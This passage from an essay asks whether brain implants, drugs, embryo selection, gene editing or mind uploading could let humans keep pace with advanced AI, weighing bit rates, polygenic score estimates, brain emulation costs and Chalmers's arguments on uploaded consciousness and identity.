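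Cursor scores are not comparable with the figures for language. A person who clicks one correct square a second on a grid of 900 conveys nearly 10 bits a second, because each square is as likely as any other. Results also depend on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for a mouse, far below Neuralink's figure for a mouse. It measured only 0.3 to 0.5 for Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery. Each device should therefore be compared with a mouse in the same test. On that basis, Neuralink's best users have matched a healthy hand, while the headband is more than ten times slower.

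The other two companies have less to report. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that, by its own account, its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used its implant to answer open-ended questions in her own words and to talk to her grandchildren by phone. Synchron avoids open brain surgery by threading a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Ten people received the implant in the company's first two trials. In its early published results, two men with ALS used the implant to click and an eye tracker to move the pointer, and typed about 14 and 20 correct characters a minute, which is a third of a bit a second at best.

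The table sets the results for text beside ordinary ways of producing it, at six bits a word.

| Way of producing words | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary typing | 40 | 4 |
| Neuralink's fastest typing (company figure) | 40 | 4 |
| Harrell's implant at home | 56 | 5.6 |
| Fastest speech implant of 2023 | 78 | 7.8 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 12 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 15 |
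| AI model at 100 tokens a second | 4,500 | 450 |

An implant that let Harrell communicate at 56 words a minute restored most of his social and working life, but a healthy person who gave up their voice for the same implant would be worse off.

### Merge Labs

Merge Labs, Sam Altman's company, launched in January 2026 with about $252 million from investors including OpenAI. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information by ultrasound, which penetrates deep into the brain. The company hopes to reach far more neurons than implanted electrodes can, without placing devices in the brain tissue.

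Ultrasound can detect brain activity indirectly, because active regions draw more blood. Researchers at Caltech, some of whom later helped to found Merge Labs, used it to work out which of eight directions a monkey intended to move in. A choice among eight directions conveys three bits, but blood flow takes seconds to respond. If each reading took two seconds, the system could convey at most 1.5 bits a second, even without errors.

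The molecules are meant to avoid that delay. Mikhail Shapiro, a founder of Merge Labs, studies tiny air-filled protein shells, made by bacteria, that reflect ultrasound. His laboratory has put the genes for these shells into other cells and used ultrasound to see those cells inside living mice. If neurons made similar proteins that changed when the neurons fired, a scanner might follow their activity more directly. This would require gene therapy in a healthy brain, which carries its own risks and may be hard to reverse.

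Ultrasound can also influence neurons, so it might send information into the brain as well as read it out. But from outside the skull, it usually affects a spot some millimetres across, which contains tens of thousands of neurons or more. That may be precise enough to change someone's mood or alertness, but it is far too imprecise to convey an idea.

When Merge Labs launched, it had a research plan but no device that people could use. The evidence for its approach came from university studies, mostly in animals. If the company succeeds, its greatest contribution may be a brain interface safe enough for healthy people to consider, which would remove one obstacle to merging with AI. The interface's users would still face the limits on thinking that Zheng and Meister describe.

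### Raising reasoning, not output

Throughput measures how fast a person makes choices, not how good those choices are. In a typical chess position, a player has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys just under five bits. A grandmaster who beats a beginner has the same throughput as the beginner if both take a minute per move.

To improve the beginner's move, an implant would have to change how she thinks before she chooses it, perhaps by letting her keep more of the position in mind or examine several lines of play at once. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. He added that almost nothing is known about why they cannot, so engineers would be trying to remove a limit that neuroscientists do not understand.

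A computer could instead do the analysis and send her the result. The implant would then have to detect which moves she was considering and return the answer in a form she could use. But she could hear which move to make through an earphone. Unless the implant also gave her some understanding of why the move was good, it would be a tool, like Erler and Müller's calculator, and she would play no better without it.

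The closest experiments to an enhancing implant have tested memory. People with severe epilepsy sometimes have electrodes in their brains for a few weeks while doctors look for the source of their seizures, and some volunteer for research. In 2018 a team at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California stimulated patients' hippocampus, which is essential to memory, with patterns modelled on each patient's own brain activity when they remembered correctly. Memory scores rose by about 35%. A second team, led by the University of Pennsylvania, tested 25 patients and stimulated the brain only when a decoder predicted that the patient was about to forget a word. Recall rose by 15%, so someone who would have remembered 20 words would remember about 23.

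Epilepsy often damages memory, so people with epilepsy may have more room to improve than healthy people. A 2023 trial tested an ability closer to reasoning than remembering words is. Five people with lasting brain injuries received stimulation deep in the brain and became, on average, 32% faster at a test of alternating between numbers and letters in order. The trial aimed to restore attention that the injuries had impaired. No one knows whether the same stimulation would help or disturb an uninjured brain.

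Researchers have tested healthy people only with devices outside the skull. In a 2013 experiment, 20 volunteers solved difficult logic puzzles about 15% faster while a weak current alternated 40 times a second over the front of the head. Results in this field often conflict, and a 2015 review found no reliable effect on thinking from a single session with a steady current. Even if the 15% gain is real, it is small compared with the gains AI models have made in a few months.

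No published experiment has shown that an implant makes a healthy person reason better. There has been little chance to test this, because the only known healthy recipient is Kennedy, the neurologist who tested his electrodes on himself. A convincing trial would switch the implant on and off without telling the volunteers, and give them problems they had not practised. It would also have to show that the implant helps more than the same assistance on a screen, because otherwise nobody would need the surgery.

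## How much could genetic enhancement add, and how soon?

Healthy people already take drugs in the hope of thinking better, and the drugs help a little. In 2020 the psychologist Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found that modafinil raised scores on cognitive tests by about 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by about 0.21, while amphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these gains are equivalent to about two and three points, and they wear off with the drug. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (2020), Repantis, Bovy and colleagues tested single doses on healthy men. Methylphenidate improved their memory a day later and caffeine helped them sustain attention, but modafinil had no measurable benefit. A 2015 review, *Pills or Push-Ups*, concluded that such drugs work no better than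 computer training, exercise or sleep. Electrical stimulation looks similar, as a 2023 meta-analysis of 102 studies of alternating current found modest to moderate improvements.

Genes have a much larger influence, accounting for roughly half of the differences in IQ between people who grow up in similar conditions.

### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. A polygenic score adds up these small effects to predict a person's intelligence. In embryo selection, a laboratory takes a few cells from each IVF embryo, reads the DNA and calculates the embryo's score. The parents then decide which embryo to implant.

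Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain is:

gain = expected maximum of *n* draws × accuracy × genetic spread between siblings

The expected maximum is how far above the mean the best of *n* embryos falls on average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the real genetic differences among the embryos, ranging from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

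IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. If genes account for half of that, the genetic variance is about 112. About half of that, or 56, is between siblings in the same family, so genetic differences among siblings have a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points.

Selecting the best of ten embryos with a perfect genetic score would add 1.54 × 1 × 7.5, or about 11.5, IQ points. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, got the same figure by simulating ten million couples. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes this gain as the difference between a clerical job and a professional one.

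Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. A hundred would raise the ceiling to about 19 points, and a thousand to about 24. Most patients have far fewer. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, puts the median at about five, and with five embryos even a perfect genetic score would add only 8.7 points. The best embryo may also fail to survive freezing or to implant, and the parents then have to use the next best. Allowing for such losses, the analysis estimated that the genetic scores available in 2016 would add 0.4 to 0.7 points for typical patients.

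It is harder to predict differences between siblings from their genes than differences between strangers. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and share social circumstances, so a genetic score can include effects of money or schooling as if they were genetic. Such a score might predict which of two strangers will do better at school but be much worse at ranking two embryos that would grow up in the same home. Researchers therefore check whether a score can predict differences between siblings, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains.

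In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues published an early empirical estimate in Cell. Using the polygenic scores then available, they calculated that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. They also examined 28 large families whose children had grown up. The sibling with the highest polygenic score for height was the tallest in only seven of them, even though polygenic scores predict height better than intelligence.

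### What the companies claim

Polygenic scores have improved since 2019, and companies now sell them to parents. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by an enthusiast, credits Heliospect's service with adding 3 to 7 IQ points. Herasight tests embryos for traits including height, longevity and IQ, according to *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026). Orchid focuses on preventing disease, according to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*.

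Nucleus Genomics has made the boldest public claim. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies* (2026) reports that in September its founder announced a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Nucleus's white paper, this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. But a couple who skipped the test would, on average, get an average embryo. The expected gain from testing is therefore half the gap between best and worst, or about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five, as the white paper acknowledges.

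Nucleus's arithmetic is sound if its accuracy figure is right. Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. On the assumptions above, half of that variance is genetic, so the score accounts for about 38% of the genetic part. The accuracy is the square root of 0.38, or about 0.62, and 1.54 × 0.62 × 7.5 is about 7.1 points.

The 19% includes a correction for noise in the test. Nucleus checked its genetic score against a UK Biobank reasoning test that has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and results from two sittings correlate at only about 0.6. The correction is legitimate in principle because parents care about a child's ability, not her score on a short quiz. If Nucleus used a reliability of 0.6, the uncorrected figure would be about 11.5% of the variance, and the gain from ten embryos would be about 5.5 points.

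*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis on the blog The Infinitesimal, estimates that selecting among ten embryos with scores of this type could add at most about 6 IQ points. This limit is based on a large sibling study's estimate that common variants explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ. The 14% figure was not corrected for noisy tests, which may explain why Nucleus claims to have exceeded the limit. If the tests in that study were as unreliable as the Biobank's, the limit would be nearly 8 points.

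| Basis of the estimate | Accuracy | IQ points, best of 5 | IQ points, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 1 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Nucleus's claim (2026) | 0.62 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Ceiling in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 0.53 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus's claim without the test correction | 0.48 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Scores available in 2019 | about 0.3 | 2.5 | 3 |

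Herasight has published results much like Nucleus's, based on 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain and 736 in the United States. But it keeps how it calculates its score secret for commercial reasons, so independent researchers cannot verify the prediction. The score also works less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the training data came from Europeans. Among American children, the effect was about a third smaller for African Americans and about 40% smaller for East Asian Americans, although the East Asian sample was small.

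The week before Nucleus's launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying its service can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening is unproven and that clinics should not yet use it. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, reports that fertility doctors and geneticists advise caution.

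Even if the companies' numbers are right, a family may not notice any benefit, because siblings differ for many reasons that the score misses. On Nucleus's figures, a child from the top-scoring embryo would have a higher IQ than one from a randomly chosen sibling embryo about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the embryo were picked at random. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives 8 points as the typical difference when someone retakes an IQ test a month later, which is slightly more than the expected gain.

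The effect on a population depends on how many parents take part. About one in forty American children is born after IVF. If each of them gained five points, the average for their age group would rise by an eighth of a point. The effect on the number of exceptionally able people would be larger. Among ordinary children, about 1.4 in a thousand have an IQ above 145. If a group's average rose by seven points, about 5.7 in a thousand would, four times as many.

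### Larger gains from lab-grown eggs

The main limit on selection is the number of eggs. If scientists could make eggs from skin or blood cells, a couple might choose among hundreds of embryos. At the accuracy Nucleus claims, choosing the best of a hundred would add about 12 points. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said lab-grown eggs and sperm were a priority for this reason.

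Shulman and Bostrom described a more powerful use for them, iterated embryo selection, which fits several generations of breeding into a few years. A laboratory would choose the embryos with the highest scores, take stem cells from them, and turn those cells into eggs and sperm, a step Shulman and Bostrom expected to take six months or less. It would then combine the eggs and sperm into new embryos, select again, and repeat, and only the final embryos would become children.

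Ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would take about five years. If the genetic score predicted IQ perfectly and each round added the full 11.5 points, the total gain would be 115 points. At an accuracy of 0.62, it would be about 70. Both figures are too high, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation. The score would also become less accurate as repeated reshuffling separated the DNA markers it uses from the variants that affect the brain. Nobody knows what an IQ of 200 would mean, because researchers have calibrated both the tests and the genetic scores on people within the normal range.

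The method also has social drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom note that a programme would need to start with many donors to avoid harmful inbreeding. With many donors, the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which might make the method less appealing. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that the embryos could be so expensive to produce that couples would have to share the same few lines.

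Biologists have completed part of the cycle in mice. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues made eggs from mouse skin cells, bred healthy pups from them, and derived new stem cells from embryos produced with the eggs. Researchers have turned human stem cells into early precursors of eggs and sperm, but not into mature eggs or sperm. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University bypassed stem cells by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs whose own nuclei they had removed. They made and fertilised 82 eggs this way. About 9% of the embryos reached the stage at which a clinic would transfer them, and all had abnormal chromosomes. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle.

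### Editing many variants

Genome editing could add variants that neither parent carries. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, 35 successful edits would match the gain Nucleus claims for choosing among ten embryos, and 500 would add 100 points, provided the effects kept adding up.

But researchers don't know which variants to change. A polygenic score relies on markers that people tend to inherit together with the variants that affect the brain. These markers work for selection because an embryo inherits long stretches of DNA containing both, but editing a marker alone would leave the cause untouched. If only one edit in four changed a variant that affects the brain, 35 edits would add less than two points.

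Many variants also affect more than one trait. In an example from Pearce's *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), mice engineered to have extra copies of a receptor gene learned faster but were also more sensitive to pain. Evidence from people is more reassuring. Herasight found that American children with higher scores for intelligence had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no more autistic traits. But these children had ordinary combinations of variants, and the pattern may not hold for someone with hundreds of rare changes.

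Geneticists also cannot explain some findings. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites an analysis of UK Biobank data in which variants associated with higher intelligence in children who inherited them tended to be associated with lower intelligence in children whose parents carried them but did not pass them on. The suspected cause is hidden confounding rather than a real reversal of effect. Either way, scores built from such data may contain errors that would appear only in the edited children or their descendants.

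Editing can damage an embryo. In 2020 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University tried to repair a gene for blindness in human embryos. About half of the cuts went unrepaired, and the embryos lost large pieces of a chromosome or all of it. Newer tools can change a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. Researchers in George Church's laboratory at Harvard used them to edit about 13,000 sites at once in a line of human cells. The sites were copies of one repeated sequence, so one guide molecule could find them all. But variants for intelligence are in thousands of different places, and each would need its own guide. Anomaly said that editing many variants at once might be "quite a few years away".

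Pearce observes that long-term safety trials of radical genetic enhancement in people would also take decades, and would be hard to control because everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique. He expects enhancement through successive generations to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and puts more hope in adults editing their own genes with the help of AI. Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but the treatment would have to reach billions of cells in a brain that had already finished developing. Nobody has shown that this would raise intelligence.

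### A child born in 2028

A child conceived through embryo selection next year could be born in 2028, turn 20 in 2048, and might finish training as a scientist around 2055. In 2001 Kurzweil dismissed genetic engineering as too slow because of this kind of delay. Whether she would be trained in time to compete with advanced AI depends on when it is developed, and forecasts of that date differ by decades.

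The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to take over programming at AI companies by around 2030 and thinks much more capable systems could follow within a few years. The child would be two in 2030. If this forecast is right, no genetic enhancement that starts with an embryo could help anyone compete with AI unless AI development were delayed for a long time.

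The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that requires AI to outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among the strong forecasters.

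On these forecasts, the child would be about 20 when AGI arrived. There is about an even chance that it would arrive later, which might give her some years of work first. But AI could take over many occupations before it could do them all, and an extra seven IQ points would probably not protect her from software that could do her whole job. The institute has said that recent progress suggests the median expert is too cautious.

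Stronger methods would take longer. Even if scientists could safely make human eggs and sperm from stem cells by 2036, which is optimistic, ten rounds of selection would take until 2041. A child born in 2042 would be 25 in 2067. Genetic enhancement could matter greatly to people's prospects against AI if AGI arrived in the last third of the century, or if governments held it back until then.

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought lab-grown eggs and sperm could make the changes very large. Even a modest rise in ability might be worth having for its effects on health or science, but genetic enhancement is a poor way to compete with advanced AI, which may arrive before an enhanced child starts school.

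### Raising human intelligence before building AI

One proposal is to stop developing advanced AI, use genetics or other means to produce much more capable people, and have them work out how to build AI safely. The plan would need only enough exceptionally capable researchers to solve that scientific problem, so most people would not have to keep up with AI.

The idea goes back at least to the early 2010s. Carl Shulman began his work on embryo selection while a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), which announced that work, also discussed what repeated selection could mean for efforts to make AI safe.

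Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone. They want an international ban on building it, and they see making people smarter as one of the better uses of the time a ban would provide. In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs but said he might exempt systems trained only to solve problems in biology. Such systems could help with enhancement.

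Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, has worked out the genetic version in more detail. He founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes strong genetic enhancement. He argues that a small number of exceptional people make a large share of difficult discoveries, so having many more of them would improve the chance of solving problems no one has solved. If repeated selection raised a group's average IQ by 45 points, its average member would have a level of ability that only about one person in 740 has now. Benson-Tilsen also disputes confident predictions that AI will arrive within a few years. If there is a fair chance that AI will take several decades, a project that needs 30 years is worth starting.

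That is a good reason to fund research, but governments would still have to enforce a ban for about 40 years on the timetable above, while chips improved and each country suspected the others of cheating. Buterin's worry about small groups with some processors and laptops applies here too. The more advanced AI is when the ban begins, the less work anyone would need to do in secret to finish developing it.

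More capable people might also make the danger worse. In *SRG 4*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant suggested that people with greatly enhanced intelligence might be able to reduce the risk of human extinction, and another replied that smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas. Benson-Tilsen takes this objection seriously and has written about how enhancement could speed up AI. Parents can't choose a child's career, and AI companies pay well, so some enhanced children might grow up to work on AI. A ban would have to last into their adulthood, when some of them would be unusually good at evading it.

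Supporters can reply that safety research needs rare insight more than AI development does, because companies can improve their models by adding computing power. This may be true, but it is hard to test. The case for enhancement also depends on whether ordinary researchers would fail even with 40 more years. If they would succeed, the ban alone would give them enough time, and enhancement would add little. Enhancement could decide the outcome if the problem is too hard for anyone now alive, and it would then be worth waiting for the children to grow up.

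## Would moving a mind onto a computer keep a person in the race?

Brain implants leave people thinking at their usual speed, and genetically enhanced children need about two decades to grow up. Uploading might avoid both limits, because a program can run faster on better hardware. If human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, an upload running 45 times faster than a living brain could produce words as quickly as an AI model that writes 100 tokens a second. No enhancement that keeps the thinking in the living brain offers a gain of that size, and Chalmers expects that people who want to match machines in the long run will probably have to give up their biological core. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he describes three ways to do this.

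### Three ways to upload

Many people expect destructive uploading, which destroys the original brain, to come first. Technicians would freeze a brain and record its neurons and the connections between them, layer by layer. They would then load the records into a computer model that reproduces how neurons behave.

In gradual uploading, tiny robots would enter a living brain and each attach to one neuron. The robot would learn how that neuron responds to its neighbours and then take its place, perhaps sending the computation by radio to a machine outside the body. The robots would move from neuron to neuron until they had replaced them all, and the person could stay awake throughout.

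Nondestructive uploading would leave the brain intact and make a digital copy of it. It would need a scanner that works from outside the head, as MRI does, but records individual neurons and synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. Chalmers wrote that no such technology was on the horizon. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write that it will probably never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain.

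Chalmers also wonders whether a superintelligent AI could reconstruct a dead person from videos, writings and medical records. Zanichelli and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but the diary holds far less information than her brain. If asked about a childhood holiday the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up. The researchers call such a model a simulation because it only matches a person's outputs. An emulation reproduces the brain processes that cause those outputs, so it would either remember the holiday or report that it did not.

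### How far brain emulation has come

Researchers have mapped every neuron in the brain of an adult fruit fly, about 140,000 of them, with more than 50 million synapses. To make such a map, known as a connectome, they cut a dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and use software to trace the neurons from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, which took 33 person-years for the fruit fly map.

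In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model of the fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. The map determined how strongly each neuron affected the next, and the researchers tuned only one number, which scaled every connection. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-tasting neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. But its neurons fire only when something stimulates them, and the model cannot learn, fly or court a mate.

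Eon Systems, a startup where Shiu works, said in March 2026 that it had connected this model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the virtual fly rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had published the code for the brain but not for the new part, its link to the body.

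A newer map of a male fly covers its whole central nervous system, which *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) puts at about 166,700 neurons. Programmers soon used the map to build programs that seemed to play Doom and Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) replied that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber program worked on only one track and made little use of what the fly saw.

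The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains some 120,000 of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and people have checked only a small fraction of them. Modellers have simulated pieces of this size, including a column of about 52,000 neurons modelled in detail.

Researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of the human brain, less than a millionth of the total. Software found roughly 16,000 cells in it, and people had checked 104 of them when the data came out. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has nevertheless simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The team estimated the wiring from MRI scans of one author's brain, which are too coarse to show individual neurons. Each simulated neuron had a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one, and the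 simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At the slower speed, an hour of thought would take five days. To write as fast as the AI model, an upload would have to run roughly 3,000 to 5,000 times faster than this simulation.

In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates that a convincing emulation of a mouse brain would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. A human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He describes these figures as optimistic and says the cost could easily be ten times higher and the human date 20 to 50 years later. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a timeline of a few decades.

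Those prices depend on mapping becoming much cheaper. The first connectome, of a worm, cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, projects about $1 by 2030. Even at that price, a human connectome would cost $86 billion before anyone built a model from it. Finishing one within a decade would take about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes. Schons hopes to avoid much of this with a technique that swells brain tissue until synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and with software that corrects most tracing errors. He doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as the tracing, because so much of the work is handling tissue.

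Running the emulation would also be expensive. Schons estimates that a human brain made of very simple model neurons would need about 20,000 current chips, and that the chips would still spend much of their time moving data. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, an hour of one upload's thinking would cost at least $40,000. If that cost halved every two years, it would fall to about $40 after 20 years.

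The late 2040s is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates for AGI and nearly two decades after the AI Futures Project's date for automated programming. Schons also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people. Such emulations could compete with AI, but they would not be copies of anyone, so they would not keep any existing person in the race.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

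An electron microscope shows which neurons connect but reveals little about the molecules at each connection. Those molecules determine whether a signal excites or quiets the next neuron, and by how much, so two synapses that look alike may have different effects. Shiu's model used software predictions of the type of each neuron's signals and treated every synapse of a given type as equally strong.

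Brains also use chemical signals that spread beyond individual synapses. Researchers have found between 500 and 850 peptides (short chains of amino acids) in the mouse brain, and about half of them are classical signalling peptides. Hormones and non-neuronal cells also affect how neurons behave. Nobody knows how much of this an emulation would need to reproduce.

Scientists could fill some gaps by recording the neurons in action, but they have not recorded all the neurons at once even in the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons at once, for a few minutes, in worms that cannot move. Since no one can record a whole human brain, anyone emulating one would have to infer how its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Schons calls this approach speculative.

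A connectome also records the brain's connections at a single moment, and an emulation needs rules for how those connections change. Without those rules, an uploaded accountant might remember her old clients but be unable to learn a new client's name.

A map of a person's brain might not let anyone recover what she knew. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, helps run a campaign offering $100,000 for the first real demonstration that someone can read a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain. Unlike a generic emulation, which would only have to act like a human being, an upload of a particular person would need her memories, and those may depend on the details that a wiring diagram omits.

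### Would an upload be conscious?

Even if engineers solve all of this, an upload might behave just like the original and still feel nothing. Biological theorists of consciousness think that only living systems can have experiences. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a silicon system organised like a brain would be conscious. Chalmers, who favours functionalism, admits that nobody knows how a computer could be conscious, but adds that nobody knows how a mass of neurons could be either.

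His main argument relies on gradual uploading. Suppose that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time until none are left, and that each electronic part responds to every signal exactly as the original neuron did. Her brain sends the same commands to her muscles, so she behaves as before and still says that she is conscious. By the end, her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded away or stayed.

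If her consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron ended a full mental life. Chalmers then imagines the surgeons replacing that neuron in ten smaller pieces. Either her consciousness fades over the ten replacements, or it vanishes with one of them, in which case the surgeons can divide that piece too. Anyone who believes in a sudden disappearance eventually has to say that all her experience depended on a tiny part of one cell.

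If her consciousness faded, then at some stage she might have seen only in black and white while sincerely praising the colours of a sunset. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a mind that works normally could be so wrong about its own experience. He concludes that consciousness stays, and that it depends on a system's organisation. He thinks a simulation of a conscious mind would itself be conscious, just as a simulated computer is still a computer, although a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

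The philosopher John Searle, who held that brains produce consciousness through their biology, imagined the operation differently in 1992. His patient feels her experience shrinking but hears her own voice say, against her will, that she can see a red object. This is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's assumptions, because if the electronic parts do everything the neurons did, nothing in her brain has changed that could produce the thought that something is wrong.

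A biological theorist would do better to accept that she would not notice the change in her experience. People can be badly wrong about their experience. For example, some patients who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex insist that they can still see. Chalmers can answer that these patients' brains are malfunctioning, while hers processes everything normally. But to a biological theorist, losing the biology is itself a malfunction, even if it never affects what she does. Chalmers's argument makes that view look strange but does not refute it.

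*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes Schneider's proposed "chip test", in which doctors would put a chip in place of tissue in a part of the brain that supports consciousness, then ask the patient what had changed. If she reported losing part of her experience, the chip would have failed as a substitute. The test could expose a bad chip, and repeated failures would suggest that the perfect replacements in Chalmers's argument are impossible. It could not settle the dispute about a perfect chip, because the patient would report normal experience whether or not she had any.

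The neuroscientist Christof Koch defends a theory on which consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects within the hardware. He thinks an ordinary computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would experience almost nothing, although a machine physically built like a brain might be conscious. Chalmers treats electronic parts inside the skull and processes on a distant computer as versions of the same procedure, but if Koch is right, the two could have very different results for the patient.

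Chalmers predicts that once people have friends with partly electronic brains, few will doubt that those friends are conscious. He is probably right about how people would react, but they would react the same way if the friends felt nothing. If consciousness requires a biological brain, as biological theorists argue, uploads could win work from AI systems without being conscious.

### Would it be the same person?

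A conscious upload could still be someone else. Chalmers compares it to a twin identical to him down to the last molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

He makes the case against uploading with a man called Dave. A scanner copies Dave's brain without harming it, so afterwards there are two conscious beings, BioDave with the original body and DigiDave on the computer. Most people would say that BioDave still owns Dave's house and that DigiDave is a copy. The argument continues:

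1. When the original survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original survives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.
3. Therefore, destructive uploading does not preserve Dave.

Optimists usually appeal to psychological continuity, the view that a person survives if someone later inherits her memories, beliefs and character in the right way. DigiDave inherits all of Dave's, so on this view Dave would wake up on the computer after a destructive scan. But if the scan leaves the original alive, BioDave inherits them too. If both are Dave, they are the same person, yet one may have a headache while the other does not.

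Some optimists reply that a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely. On this view, Dave is BioDave as long as BioDave exists, and otherwise he is DigiDave. This blocks step 2, but it makes whether DigiDave is Dave depend on something outside DigiDave. If a technician forgot to destroy the old brain, DigiDave would not be Dave, although nothing about DigiDave himself would be different.

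Chalmers thinks optimists do better to treat the scan as a person dividing in two. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons putting the halves of one brain into two bodies, so that two people wake up remembering the same life. He argued that the original person is not identical to either of them, but has everything that matters in survival. Dave could then regard DigiDave's future much as he regards his own, which makes it harder to say why BioDave, rather than DigiDave, should keep the house.

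Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being uploaded. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that someone would survive a teleporter that rebuilt her from new matter, and 31% thought she would die. When David Bourget and Chalmers asked about uploading itself in 2020, just over half said the person would die and just over a quarter said she would survive.

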